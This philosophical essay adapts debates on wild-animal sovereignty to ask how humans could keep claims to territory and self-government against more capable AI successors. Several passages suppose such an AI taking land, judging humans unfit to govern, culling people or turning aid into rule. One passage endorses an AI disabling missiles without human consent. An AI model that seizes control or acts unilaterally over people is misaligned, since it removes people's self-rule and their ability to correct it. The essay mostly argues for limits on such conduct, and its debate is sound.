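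Control is also a bad ground for anyone who expects to lose it. If a community's claim to its territory rests on control, the claim shrinks as an invader advances and vanishes once the invasion succeeds. Colonized peoples still had a claim to their land after they lost control of it, so their claim must have rested on something else.

### Labor and ownership

Another way to protect habitat is to let animals own it. The philosopher John Hadley argued for this in a 2015 book on habitat rights, and Steve Cooke's *Animal Kingdoms* (2017) considers the same kind of right. Bradshaw, a law professor, explains how ownership could work in the United States. Human trustees would hold land for all the animals in an ecosystem and have a legal duty to manage it for them. They could sell land, but only under rules designed to protect the animals.

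Bradshaw argues that American law already partly recognizes animals' property rights. Congress set aside the Pribilof Islands in Alaska for the northern fur seal in 1869. A 1904 New York law forbade people to disturb beaver dams, and a court applying it refused to make the state pay a landowner for trees that beavers had felled. A landowner may not cut down a tree in which a bald eagle has nested. Bradshaw writes that the eagle's work in building the nest creates a property right that outranks the landowner's.

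The eagle example recalls John Locke's theory that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labor with them, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for others. This ground has some appeal for the less capable side. Labor does not require great intelligence, and the theory favors whoever worked the land first, so a field would not change hands just because an AI successor could plow it better. (Locke's remarks about wasted land are less friendly to the first occupant, and the better-use argument draws on them.)

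A claim based on labor covers only what people have worked on, so a town might have no claim to the forest above it or the aquifer below it. Locke's condition that people leave enough and as good for others could also count against humans. They have divided up nearly all the habitable land on Earth, and a later AI population could complain that nothing as good was left for it.

Another weakness of the American examples is that the eagle's work would give it no legal protection without a statute, which Congress could repeal. Bradshaw leaves open whether repeal would count as taking the eagle's property. Humans with only property rights would be in the same position, because ownership depends on a government to define and protect it. Ownership also does not explain why that government should be a human one.

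### Political life

Donaldson and Kymlicka, in *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), put much more weight on what animals do together. Their central claim is that many animals are political beings who, as members of political communities, are entitled to collective self-determination. This is much the same right they defended as "sovereignty" in *Zoopolis*, but Donaldson told Meijer that they no longer use the word because some readers took them to be defending the modern nation-state.

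By politics they mean the ways in which members of a group shape their life together, such as making decisions, settling conflicts and bringing up newcomers. Politics does not have to involve abstract debate, but it does involve norms, which members can break. *Scale Political* gives the example of a dog that plays too roughly and then apologizes so that the game can go on. They write that a rule no animal ever broke would be a biological regularity, not a norm.

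Donaldson and Kymlicka's strongest evidence shows animals learning new ways of living together. The 20 or so species of macaque range from highly despotic to fairly egalitarian. When researchers raised rhesus macaques from despotic groups alongside the more tolerant stump-tailed macaques, the rhesus monkeys became more peaceable. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that macaques learn these habits from one another rather than inheriting them. The experiment supports this for the rhesus monkeys, but it does not show that every difference among the species is learned.

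The other main case is a troop of olive baboons that Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share studied. The troop had relied on a strict hierarchy and coercion until tuberculosis killed its dominant males. The remaining baboons, led by adult females, did not fight to take their places and became more tolerant and cooperative. Young males who joined from other troops adopted the new culture, which continued after all the original survivors had died.

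Donaldson describes this as a collective judgment, in which the baboons experienced a different way of living, preferred it and kept it going. A skeptic could accept the observations but say that newcomers calmed down simply because nobody attacked them. The evidence also comes from one troop after one accident.

The evidence matters because, as Donaldson told Meijer, she and Kymlicka must show that animals are competent at politics to show that they have a right to it. If animal groups lived only by "rule by bullies", as the primatologist Frans de Waal calls this view of them, it would be unclear why humans had to respect their ways. Donaldson and Kymlicka take their test, the "first question of politics", from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The test is whether a group can live together and make decisions peacefully, in ways its members accept, or only through violence and coercion. They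 argue that many animal groups pass.

This differs from Kymlicka's statement to GBS Schweiz that wild animals have sovereignty rights because they share a need and face a common injustice, not because they have achieved communal harmony. On that account, a community that governs itself badly keeps its claim, whereas on the newer account the claim depends partly on how well the community governs itself. Somebody therefore has to judge the quality of its self-government.

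If the human claim to territory rests on how well humans do politics, humans should worry about who would judge that. Donaldson and Kymlicka write that animal politics is often more legitimate than much of human politics, if legitimacy requires living sustainably. An AI successor could agree and still conclude that neither macaques nor humans do politics well enough to be left alone.

The best protection against this is Donaldson and Kymlicka's own attack on what the political theorist Stacy Clifford Simplican calls the capacity contract. Under this idea, legitimate government comes from an agreement among people who can deliberate and justify themselves in abstract terms, and those who qualify govern both themselves and everyone who falls short. Donaldson objects that this turns animals and many humans into wards of self-appointed rulers. Humans could make the same objection to AI successors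 that counted only their own level of reasoning as real politics.

Williams's test sets a lower bar and depends largely on the members themselves. If Danes accept how Denmark settles its disagreements, a successor's better institutions do not make them accept it any less. The test does not remove the danger, though, because Donaldson also says that the legitimacy of a group's politics is a matter of degree, which invites comparison, and because many people live under governments they don't accept. The question of failed states is how badly a community can govern itself before outsiders may step in.

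### Care for the land

Papadopoulos proposes what the scholar Shiri Pasternak calls grounded authority, a ground that does not start from European ideas of the state. The Algonquins of Barriere Lake, in Quebec, have this form of authority over land, which comes partly from knowing the land and looking after it. Future chiefs learn the land through their elders' stories. A chief then decides where families will live and hunt, based on what the land can sustain and each family's long relationship with particular places.

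Papadopoulos argues that wild animals can have the same kind of authority, because they know the land too. The Algonquins learned about medicinal plants by watching animals, such as moose that use balsam fir on wounds. Several communities can hold this authority over the same forest, as long as each leaves enough for the others. Animals' authority comes from their own relationship to the land, whether or not any human government recognizes it. Gregory Tague's *An Ape Ethic and the Question of Personhood*, in The Montreal Review, similarly proposes leaving vast tracts of tropical forest under the stewardship of great apes because their way of life sustains the forest.

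A moose's knowledge of its forest counts no less because a botanist knows more. Likewise, people who had farmed a river delta for a thousand years without ruining it would have authority there that an AI successor lacked, at least at first. The successor might soon learn as much about the delta from sensors in every stream, and after some decades of restraint it might also have a record of caring for the land.

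Grounded authority depends on treating the land with respect, and humans have a poor record of doing so. Papadopoulos discusses the elk of Yellowstone, which multiplied until they were depleting their own ecosystem and humans reintroduced wolves. Papadopoulos holds that the elk as a community keep their authority, but that such misuse may justify others in intervening. Humans have done much more damage. Bradshaw writes that tens of thousands of species die out every year, largely because of land development and other human activity. A successor could accept that humans belong on the land and still claim a right to limit their numbers or consumption.

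Papadopoulos's account of hunting creates another risk. On this account, hunters can respect a community of martens while killing some of its members, as long as the community can tolerate the loss and keep up its way of life. Papadopoulos says that human communities may not hunt each other, because the valuable relationships between them are more intimate. AI successors might have no intimate relationship with humans, and might conclude that they may kill a sustainable number of people. Universal basic rights rule this out, so humans who relied on grounded authority would need those rights too.

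This ground would also protect people unevenly. The Algonquins of Barriere Lake would have a far stronger claim to their territory than residents of Las Vegas would to theirs.

### Resting the claim on need

Humans could combine several of these grounds, but if a territorial claim required a need for the place, peaceful politics and a record of care all at once, a successor could defeat it by finding fault with any one of them. It would be safer to rest the claim on need and use the others as support. Politics then becomes evidence of need, since people who vote, protest and argue over school boards plainly care about governing themselves, whether or not they do it well. Care for the land can limit what a community may do with its territory without deciding whether it has a claim to it.

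This approach is weakest in its link between human flourishing and any particular place. Many wild animals can live in only one kind of habitat, but millions of people emigrate and do well. An AI successor might offer a town a better site with better houses and argue that the residents would lose nothing by moving.

Emigrants usually choose to go, and they usually join another human community that governs itself. It is different when a stronger party moves a whole community for its own purposes. In 1946 the US Navy asked the people of Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to leave so that it could test nuclear weapons there, telling them the tests were for the good of mankind. It moved them to Rongerik, an atoll that could not feed them, and within two years they were close to starving.

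A more capable AI would presumably choose a better atoll, but the islanders would still have lost their fishing grounds and their graves, and someone else would have decided where they lived. Communities that depend more on a particular place lose more in such a move. An Inuit hunting settlement would lose more than a new suburb of Dallas, and humanity as a whole has nowhere to live but the Earth.

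## Naming who holds the claim

A community's need for a place gives outsiders a reason to leave it alone there. But someone has to hold the resulting right and be able to insist on it or trade part of it away. With wild animals, it is especially hard to say who that is, because many species share any forest and some prey on others.

### Lions and gazelles

Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, argues that a group of one species cannot hold the right to rule a territory, because many species live on any piece of land and they cannot all have that same right. The holder would have to be a mixed group, and Cochrane doubts that such a group is a political community. Humans create political communities to pursue shared projects and to express feelings of belonging. Cochrane argues that a group cannot govern itself if it has no affairs of its own. The cheetahs, gazelles, vultures and locusts of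 the African savannah have no shared projects, and cheetahs succeed by killing gazelles.

Cochrane objects to the possible answer that all these animals have an interest in a flourishing ecosystem, because such an ecosystem often depends on the suffering and death of particular animals, while *Zoopolis* is supposed to be about what lets individuals flourish.

Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, adds that a sovereign community needs members who make decisions for it. Some animal groups have leaders who choose where to migrate or whether to fight, but many animals live in groups that decide nothing together. Ecologists call the living things in a habitat a community, but Horta thinks that animals that prey on one another and compete for food are no more a political community than two armies fighting each other.

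### A tool for protecting interests

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that their critics ask the questions in the wrong order. Cochrane and Horta look for communities in nature and then ask whether those communities deserve sovereignty. Donaldson and Kymlicka start with the purpose of sovereignty, which is to protect ways of life tied to a territory, and then ask which holder would serve that purpose. They call sovereignty a tool, not a reward for communities that get along well. People have often treated it this way, constructing states so that something could exercise it.

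For wild animals, they think the best holder of the claim is everyone who lives in a habitat, such as a coral reef, a watershed or a mountain range. Lions and gazelles are enemies, but both lose their home if a company plows up the savannah. Animals also depend on other species. Vultures and hyenas clear away carcasses that would spread disease, and elephants and crocodiles clear vegetation, which lets other animals move and feed. No animal can secure the habitat alone, so the right to it belongs to all of them together.

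Donaldson and Kymlicka also think their critics idealize human states. Citizens may be loners, and they fight over business, status and sexual partners. Some states contain ethnic or religious groups that do little more than tolerate one another. These groups can still depend on the same territory and have a vital interest in keeping invaders out.

This reply succeeds on protection. A baby can have a right not to be robbed long before it can manage money, and the animals of a reef can likewise have a right to the reef without a government. The reply does less to answer Horta's demand for somebody who decides. A right to territory normally includes the power to let others in, lease land or give it up. Animals don't bargain over land, so they lose little by lacking this power. Humans would need it, because an AI successor might offer a cure for cancer in exchange for Patagonia, and somebody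 would have to be entitled to accept or refuse.

### Two kinds of polity

Donaldson and Kymlicka have since moved closer to their critics on what a community is. Donaldson told Meijer that meaningful self-government needs "an enduring and relatively stable community" with rules about who belongs, not just a collection of individuals affected by a decision. By that standard, the animals of a savannah are not a self-governing community.

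In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of political community. A society-based polity, such as a wolf pack or a human nation, governs the life of a group whose members cooperate under shared norms. A place-based polity protects the land used by animals such as wolves, deer and songbirds, which share only that territory and may hunt one another there. So Cochrane's gazelles do have affairs of their own as a herd.

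Their example is the Algonquin to Adirondack corridor, which runs from Algonquin Park in Ontario to the Adirondack mountains in New York. A spur of rocky land called the Frontenac Arch joins the two regions. It was hard to farm, so few people settled there. Moose and wolves travel through it, millions of migrating birds stop there, and climate ecologists expect many species to need it as their ranges shift north. But Canada's busiest human travel route, along which half the country's people live, cuts across it, and the government plans to add a high-speed railway.

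The animals and people of the corridor can manage most of their own affairs, but none of their communities can make the government build the railway so that the route north stays open. Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore want a polity the size of the corridor. They offer no formula for drawing its boundaries, but they imagine local communities gradually taking back authority in the gaps that existing states leave.

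Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on two Indigenous treaties. Under the Dish with One Spoon, the Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe peoples treat the Great Lakes region as a dish from which all its human and animal peoples eat, each leaving enough for the others. The Two Row Wampum, which the Haudenosaunee agreed with Dutch settlers in 1613, pictures a ship and a canoe traveling side by side down a river, with neither steering the other. Donaldson and Kymlicka admire these treaties because they let peoples share land while remaining separate. They acknowledge that settler states have repeatedly violated them, which is a warning to any weaker party that relies on a treaty.

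### All humans together

Donaldson and Kymlicka do not ask who would hold a claim for humans against a more capable AI, so any application of their reply to that case is an inference. An AI successor might threaten every human, so "humanity" seems the natural claimant, but humanity consists of about two hundred states and thousands of peoples, many of them rivals and some at war.

Nobody can currently trade land on humanity's behalf. The United Nations General Assembly has no power to give away a member's territory. The nearest thing to a title held by humanity is in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which vests rights to deep-seabed minerals in "mankind as a whole" and has an international authority act for it. That authority can license mining, but it never has to make decisions about anyone's home, because nobody lives on the deep seabed.

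A world body with power over inhabited land would be dangerous, because a majority could sell a minority's homeland and keep most of the proceeds. The US Navy appealed to the good of mankind when it moved the people of Bikini, and a world parliament could do the same with more authority. A claim held by humanity as a whole might also be too easy to satisfy. If an AI successor moved everyone to Australia and left them in peace there, humanity would still have a territory, but nearly every community would have lost its own.

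Donaldson and Kymlicka have a related worry about animals and Indigenous peoples. They build their place-based polities on local commons, such as a pasture that several villages share. They distance themselves from the "global commons" because they think colonizers can use that idea to deny that particular peoples have claims to particular places.

If humanity held the claim, it would include every human but exclude wild animals. A claim to the whole Earth would include the boreal forest and the high Arctic, which the sovereignty model assigns to the animals there. Humans who accept the model can claim the places where they live and a share of what everyone needs, such as a livable climate, but not the whole planet.

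### Existing states

States have governments that can sign agreements, and other states recognize their borders. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, Bauböck stresses that states are equal as authors of international law, however unequal they are in wealth and power. Bauböck thinks this equality makes it possible for them to work together on dangers such as climate change and AI.

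Governments can also sell land without the consent of the people who live on it. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million without asking the Indigenous peoples there. A government deep in debt might make a similar deal with an AI successor, and a dictator might want to sell a rebellious province. Since each state can negotiate only for itself, the successor could bargain with them one at a time. If Chile refused to sell a desert for solar panels, Namibia might agree, and each government would know that refusing could leave it with nothing.

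If existing states held all of humanity's territorial claims, they would leave out millions of stateless people, along with refugees whose own governments drove them away. They would also poorly represent the minorities they persecute. Every human's security would depend on today's borders, many of which colonial powers drew.

### Particular peoples

A people that shares a way of life in a particular place fits the sovereignty model best. In the interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka compares what humans have done to wild animals with what European colonizers did to Indigenous peoples, and calls sovereignty the remedy in both cases. One injustice in this comparison is that displaced communities end up on someone else's land, which sets off a chain of conflicts. A claim that belonged only to humanity as a whole would do little to prevent such displacement.

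If peoples hold claims of their own, a state cannot trade those claims away. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that the Indigenous nations of the Great Lakes never ceded their right to govern themselves and their territory, and that no government in the region, Indigenous, provincial or federal, has inherent supremacy over the others. An AI successor that obtained a forest from the Canadian government would therefore have only Canada's permission. If the forest lay in an Indigenous nation's territory, the AI would need that nation's permission too.

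A people can still lose its land if a few of its members sign it away. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the southeastern United States. The elected Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the US Senate ratified it, and the army later forced the Cherokee west in a removal that killed thousands. An AI successor that could talk to every member of a people at once could easily find the few willing to sign.

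This way of assigning the claim leaves out anyone who does not belong to a recognized people with a homeland. A street in Toronto may have families from twenty countries, some of whom arrived last year. They need their homes and their city government, but they have no ancestral territory there. Elsewhere, two peoples claim the same place. Donaldson and Kymlicka use Jerusalem and Northern Ireland as examples of territory that nobody can assign exclusively to one group, and think such places need some form of power-sharing.

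Bauböck adds a reason not to rely on peoples alone to hold the claim. Some Indigenous people may justifiably renounce citizenship in the larger state, but depriving them of it would be a terrible injustice. A small nation with its own territory but no voice in any larger government could keep its forest and still have no say over the river that flows into it.

### Whether a shared threat is enough

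In their reply to Cochrane and Horta, Donaldson and Kymlicka count animals as joint holders of a claim if they depend on the same territory and face the same outside threat. If lions and gazelles meet that test, India and Pakistan seem to meet it too. All humans depend on the same atmosphere and oceans, and an AI successor that heated or darkened the Earth to suit its machines would harm them all. Humans also trade, share medicines and have some common institutions, so they are closer to being a community than savannah animals are.

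AI successors may not threaten everyone in the same way. One that wanted only hot, empty land for solar panels would threaten the people of the Sahara and might make Norwegians richer by selling them cheap power. Unlike gazelles, humans can also side with the AI, offering it their neighbors' land in return for their own safety. When Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital, thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside the Spaniards because they feared the Aztecs more. Some governments would presumably ally with an AI against their rivals for the same reason.

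If sovereignty is a tool, such defections would not cancel the claim, since the people of the Sahara need their land whatever Norway does. But they show that a shared threat cannot give humanity a common will. A union that existed only because of the threat would also not be the enduring community that Donaldson now requires for self-government.

Humanity could at most be a place-based polity covering the whole Earth. Even that goes further than Donaldson and Kymlicka, who have particular regions in mind. A polity of everyone who depends on the Earth's atmosphere would also include wolves and whales, so the argument from a shared threat does not single out humanity.

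Bauböck also argues that a place-based polity is not enough for humans. Its residents are only denizens, who do not authorize the government that protects them, and they form no collective whose will that government could represent. This arrangement may suit crows, which seek no part in human government, but humans would lose the power to make law.

It seems best to divide the claim. Particular peoples and mixed cities would hold the places where they live. States could negotiate for them but could not sell those places without their consent. Humanity as a whole would hold only what everyone depends on, such as the climate, and nobody would be entitled to trade it away. Elephant society has a similar structure. Families, bond groups and clans form at different times, and norms and leadership can change with group size.

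None of the three candidates includes unborn people. An AI that lasts indefinitely could buy a valley from one generation and keep it from the next fifty. The Indigenous treaties, which the parties have to keep renewing, suggest a way to limit this. A people could lend land to an AI successor for thirty years and let the next generation decide whether to continue, provided they could still get the land back.

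Dividing the claim would make agreements slow. A successor that wanted a river valley would need the consent of the people living there, their state and perhaps the towns downstream, and any of them could block a bargain that would help the rest. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, worries that place-based polities would put the heaviest burdens on rural, coastal and Indigenous communities. These communities would probably also receive most of the requests for land. If the successor could find nobody with the authority to sell, it would have a reason to look elsewhere or wait, but it would not be entitled to take the valley.

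## Testing whether the holder is fit to govern itself

A people can need its land and have leaders who speak for it, and still govern itself so badly that many of its members die. Several critics of *Zoopolis* argue that wild animal communities are failed states of this kind, so humans have no duty to let them govern themselves. An AI successor could make the same argument about humans.

A community that fails this test risks losing its self-government, but not its land. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s, but this did not entitle Kenya to annex any of it. Even if humans failed the test completely, AI successors would need a different argument to justify taking land for their own use.

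### Early death in the wild

Horta and Mannino base the objection on how most animals reproduce. Mannino (2015), in *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, quotes estimates that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a trout 20,000 young and a cod a million or more. If a population stays the same size, only one young per parent survives to breed. Nearly all the rest starve, fall ill or are eaten, most of them soon after birth.

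Horta concludes that most wild animals live in "irretrievably failed states". Outsiders who help a country after a war can hope to restore the life people had before it, but Horta argues that wild animals have no better past to return to, because mass early death is a normal part of how their ecosystems work.

Donaldson and Kymlicka call wild animal communities competent because they meet the challenges of their environment. Horta thinks this is true only of populations. Cod have survived as a species although almost every cod dies young, and animal rights are supposed to protect each cod. Mannino adds that if nearly every baby in a human society died in pain soon after birth, nobody would excuse the deaths as a defining feature of life there.

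The strength of this argument depends on whether newly hatched fish can suffer, which is uncertain. If a day-old cod feels nothing, many of the deaths that Horta and Mannino count harm nobody.

Cormier and Rossi, in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, make the case with mammals, whose suffering is much less in doubt. They cite an estimate that 73,000 to 86,000 gazelles join the Serengeti population each year and that predators kill 51 to 82 percent of that number. They also cite an estimate that chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, kill 15 to 35 percent of the red colobus monkeys there each year. They call this a permanent catastrophe. They think most people would deny that a human community was competent if it could not protect its members from an unending catastrophe, such as a protracted attempt at genocide. If the same standard applies to gazelles, at least some wild communities do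 not qualify for sovereignty.

### What ending predation would take

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that humans could end predation only by confining the animals. Humans would have to keep falcons away from songbirds and divide coral reefs into compartments to stop fish from eating one another. Without predators, the prey would outgrow their food supply, so humans would also have to control their breeding. Speaking about animals that live in cities, Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that "the reduced risk is not worth the loss of liberty".

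Cormier and Rossi think this exaggerates what the animals would lose. They imagine large sanctuaries where species that do not eat each other live together, while predators elsewhere eat artificial meat. Humans could stay almost out of sight. Fences would limit the animals' movement, but national borders limit human movement too, and few people think borders make a free life impossible. Protecting animals from predators also protects their autonomy, since they must be alive to have any.

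This is a good answer about fences but a less convincing one about breeding, because managers who decided how many gazelles were born each year would control a central part of gazelle life even if no gazelle ever saw them.

The two sides also disagree about how to read the animals' reactions. Donaldson and Kymlicka take the resistance of captive animals seriously because it continues after years of human management. Horta replies that a stray dog may fight off its rescuers because it fears harm, though it would welcome the rescue if it understood. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that such help can be right when it is brief and leaves the individual free afterward. People may pull a drunk away from a cliff edge or vaccinate a frightened child, but they may not keep the drunk indoors for life.

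Cormier and Rossi agree that humans should not separate lions from gazelles or otherwise interfere with wild animals for now, but only because humans know too little to intervene without causing greater harm. If humans learned enough, the duty to leave animals alone could give way to a duty to protect them.

Humans should not base their own claim on this argument because, like the appeal to fallibility in *Zoopolis*, it would no longer hold once an AI knew enough. Donaldson and Kymlicka's objection to confinement is more useful to humans because it does not depend on the outsider's ignorance.

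### Honduras and Japan

Donaldson and Kymlicka also argue that people do not treat one another this way. Murder rates in some Latin American countries are many times higher than in East Asia, yet nobody would let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and govern it to make Hondurans safer. Countries reserve forcible intervention for massive abuses such as genocide and ethnic cleansing.

Honduras had 26.2 homicides per 100,000 people in 2025, according to *Mortalidad y Otros* (2026), a bulletin from the violence observatory at the national university, UNAH. That is more than 100 times Japan's 2023 rate of 0.23, which Trading Economics' *Japan* reports from World Bank figures. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower police estimate for Honduras of 15.3, still more than 60 times the Japanese rate.

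Donaldson and Kymlicka give two reasons for leaving Honduras to the Hondurans. One is that powerful states would abuse a looser rule on intervention, claiming to protect people when they really wanted those people's resources. The other is that people care about more than safety. Hondurans have an interest in living in their own way, with the freedom to make mistakes, and a police state with curfews might have very few murders without being a good place to live.

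Cormier and Rossi answer that the degree of violence matters, and that wild animals suffer far more of it than any human society does. They also expect human societies to improve, perhaps with outside aid, whereas cod will never learn to protect their young.

The Honduran figures support Cormier and Rossi's expectation. The rate peaked at 86.5 in 2011 and has since fallen by about 70 percent. Outsiders helped without taking over. The Inter-American Development Bank, a regional lender, has worked with the country on public safety for more than 13 years, according to IDB's *How Honduras Has Reduced Criminal Violence*. The record shows that an extremely violent country can still recover under its own government. It does not show that self-government was right for Hondurans all along. Tens of thousands of people died in those years, and in 2022 the government declared a state of emergency that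 suspended some constitutional rights.

### When outsiders may help

Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, distinguishes states that have failed at something from failed states. Every state fails at something, and many have failed women and minorities badly. A failed state has lost control of its territory and is unlikely to regain it. Milburn thinks human states mostly keep control but misuse it, and that their members can come to see that they were wrong. Animal communities never had such control and cannot acquire it, so Milburn thinks the label "failed state" fits them much better.

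Milburn does not conclude that humans may do as they like with failed animal communities. Help that involves no conquest, displacement or foreign rule respects the interests that sovereignty protects, even if humans give it every day. Humans could in principle provide food and medicine to wild animals for years without settling their land or running their lives, though Milburn thinks such a program would be hard to design.

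Individual rights also limit how outsiders may help. A human may not shoot a wolf to save a deer, because the wolf has a right not to be shot. The wolf cannot understand right and wrong, so it does not violate the deer's rights by killing it. The deer's death is bad, but it is not an injustice that outsiders must prevent.

Milburn's view is more permissive than Donaldson and Kymlicka's. As Cormier and Rossi summarize Donaldson and Kymlicka's position, outsiders may intervene when a community has suffered a catastrophe, when the help supports or restores the community's sovereignty, and when the community does not reject the help. When all three conditions hold, helping is normally a duty. Milburn drops the catastrophe requirement and asks whether the help amounts to ruling the community.

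Applied to humans, either version would allow an AI successor to send medicine, food or engineers to any country that wanted them, but not to govern a country merely because it was badly run.

### Child deaths as a test case

Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest several questions for applying the test to a large preventable harm among humans, though neither they nor their critics apply them to humans facing AI. They ask whether a government is attacking its own people or failing to protect them, and whether any such failure is grossly negligent. They also ask whether the people would welcome help, and whether outsiders could remove the harm without transforming the whole society.

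An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, including about 2.3 million newborns, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children under five* (2026). Proven, low-cost measures could have prevented most of these deaths. About 130 million children are born each year, so nearly 4 in every 100 die this young.

Few of these deaths are deliberate. Most of the children die of causes such as malaria or complications of premature birth. A government that starves a rebel province is attacking its own people, and outsiders would have a strong case for stopping it, but that case would apply only to that government.

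Negligence is harder to judge. In the poorest countries, health spending from all sources comes to a few dozen dollars per person a year, and a health ministry there may be doing its best. Richer countries have less excuse. UNICEF reports that child deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but that the decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) reports 4.9 million such deaths in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2023, so progress was stalling even before donors cut global aid budgets in 2025.

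Humanity has the money and knowledge to save most of these children, so it would look grossly negligent if it were a single political community. But the governments that could help and don't are mainly to blame. An AI successor that declared humanity a failed state would also take self-government away from Niger, partly because richer countries had neglected Niger's children. It would make more sense to press the richer countries to pay.

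Most people would welcome an AI successor's help against disease. Governments already invite foreign agencies to run vaccination campaigns, and parents walk for hours to reach a clinic. Some people refuse vaccines, and gunmen in Pakistan have killed polio vaccinators. The AI could ask people what help they wanted and, for example, send bed nets to a district that had turned down the polio vaccine.

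Child deaths are concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, according to *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), a report from UN IGME, the UN group that estimates them. Within those regions, the deaths are linked to bad roads, unsafe water and early marriage, which outsiders cannot change quickly. But vaccines and malaria drugs work even in a village whose customs stay the same.

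Donaldson and Kymlicka contrast this sort of case with one where a harm is part of the social order. They cite a UN estimate that 200 million women are missing worldwide, mostly in India and China, because of practices such as infanticide, neglect of girls and sex-selective abortion. They write that nobody proposes to invade either country, because these practices are so embedded in daily life that outsiders would find them very hard to change. Ending them by force would be like chemotherapy that kills the patient along with the disease.

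Child deaths therefore give an AI successor a strong reason to help humans but only a weak reason to rule them. If the AI had a cheap and reliable malaria vaccine, withholding it out of respect for human sovereignty would be wrong.

History also gives a reason not to use Cormier and Rossi's standard to take self-government away. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. A more advanced visitor in 1700 could have judged every human society incompetent by that standard and seen little sign that any would improve. Yet people in those societies went on to develop vaccines and clean water supplies themselves. The visitor should still have shared vaccines, since many millions of children died before these advances.

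### When help becomes rule

Mannino argues that there is no sharp line between a single rescue and systematic management. If humans should save one gazelle from a predator, they seem to have the same reason to save the next. An AI successor that vaccinated the children of one district would likewise have reason to vaccinate those in the next, and could end up running every clinic in the country.

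When an AI runs clinics for humans, the number of clinics matters less than who can close them. An AI that treats every patient is still helping if the health ministry can dismiss it, reject its advice and hire someone else. It has begun to rule if it overrides the ministry or arranges things so that nobody dares to dismiss it.

The US occupation of Haiti is a warning about how helping a country can become a way to run it. Marines landed in 1915 after a crowd killed the president, and they stayed for 19 years. The Americans built roads and hospitals, but they also took control of customs and the budget, forced peasants to work on the roads, and pushed through a constitution that let foreigners own land.

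Horta objects to examples of this sort, writing that the Nazi invasion of Poland was wrong because the invaders acted for their own benefit, and that an altruistic rescue is different. An AI successor might be altruistic. But if it also wanted human land or electricity, it would gain from judging humans unfit to govern themselves, and humans would have little reason to trust its judgment. A partial safeguard would be to bar any AI that intervened from keeping land or resources afterward.

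Even a trustworthy AI might reason that humans would accept its rule if they understood the alternatives. Mannino makes this argument about wild animals, which cannot compare life in the wild with life under human management. The argument is much weaker for people, because the AI could explain its proposal and let volunteers try it. People already accept medicines whose chemistry they don't understand after seeing that others got better. If most people still said no after a fair trial, the AI could no longer argue that they would agree if they knew more.

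People might also agree too easily to be governed by an AI. Suppose a country voted to hand its government to an AI forever. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, argues that a people may dissolve itself but cannot permanently give up its right to govern itself while it continues to exist, because that would deny its future members a say. On this view, the voters could appoint the AI for a term, and the next generation could remove it.

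Some emergencies leave no time to ask first. If two countries launched nuclear missiles at each other, an AI that could disable the missiles in flight should do so, as a passerby should grab a drunk who is about to walk off a cliff. Genocide can also move quickly. In 1994 the UN withdrew most of its peacekeepers from Rwanda while militias killed some 800,000 people in about a hundred days, which shows that respecting borders can do harm too. An AI successor that stopped such a massacre would be within the limits Donaldson and Kymlicka set, as long as it then left the country to its people.

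Deaths from aging could come to count as preventable. To an AI that could halt aging, the deaths of grandparents might look as needless as the deaths of children from malaria look to a doctor. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat mortality as a fixed condition of human life, but Cormier and Rossi seem right to argue that a condition is not fixed merely because nobody can change it yet. An AI that could halt aging should offer the treatment to everyone without requiring anyone to take it.

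### Living within the land's limits

Some theorists hold that a people's right to govern itself depends on how it treats its land. Moore (2021), in *Armstrong's Resource-egalitarian theory and attachment*, argues that attachment to a place can give people a properly constrained claim to its resources. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite Moore for the condition that a people has a legitimate right to govern itself only if it lives sustainably. Many human societies would fail this condition because they deplete resources, damage the climate and leave wild animals and later generations to suffer the effects.

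Kwan's version is less demanding. A people governs itself in a particular territory and cannot keep doing so if the ecosystems there collapse, so anyone who claims the right to self-government is committed to keeping those ecosystems healthy enough to support it. Kwan describes this as a duty that a people owes to itself. The duty requires only that much ecological health, so the Dutch would probably meet it even though they have reshaped almost every acre of their country.

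A duty that people owe to themselves does not obviously give outsiders a right to enforce it. A man may owe it to himself to stop drinking, but his neighbor has no right to lock him up until he does. Nauru is a hard case because foreign companies, and later the Nauruans themselves, mined the Pacific island for phosphate until most of its interior was ruined. In the 1960s Australia offered to move the population to an island off Queensland, and the Nauruans refused because they would have ceased to be a separate, self-governing people. The decision was theirs to make despite the damage. Future Nauruans may have grounds for complaint against those who mined the island, but that would not have made Australia their rightful government.

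Donaldson and Kymlicka take from Rawls the principle that no society may recklessly use up its own resources and then claim a neighbor's. They say that outsiders may, and even must, intervene to prevent this. They think most human societies are doing it to wild animals.

If they are right, the sovereignty model permits an AI successor to stop human expansion into wild territory. It could block a new road through the boreal forest without governing the towns on either side. Humans who accept the model would have to accept this, and it might be the first thing a fair-minded successor did. The principle would also bind the successor, so an AI population that used up its own energy supply could not then rightfully claim the rivers of Norway.

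### Whether wrongdoing forfeits the claim

Donaldson and Kymlicka charge that humans undermine their own claim to self-government by destroying animals' self-government. This charge goes further than the sustainability condition. An AI successor could conclude from it that humans have forfeited their claim, or only that they are inconsistent in demanding for themselves what they deny to others.

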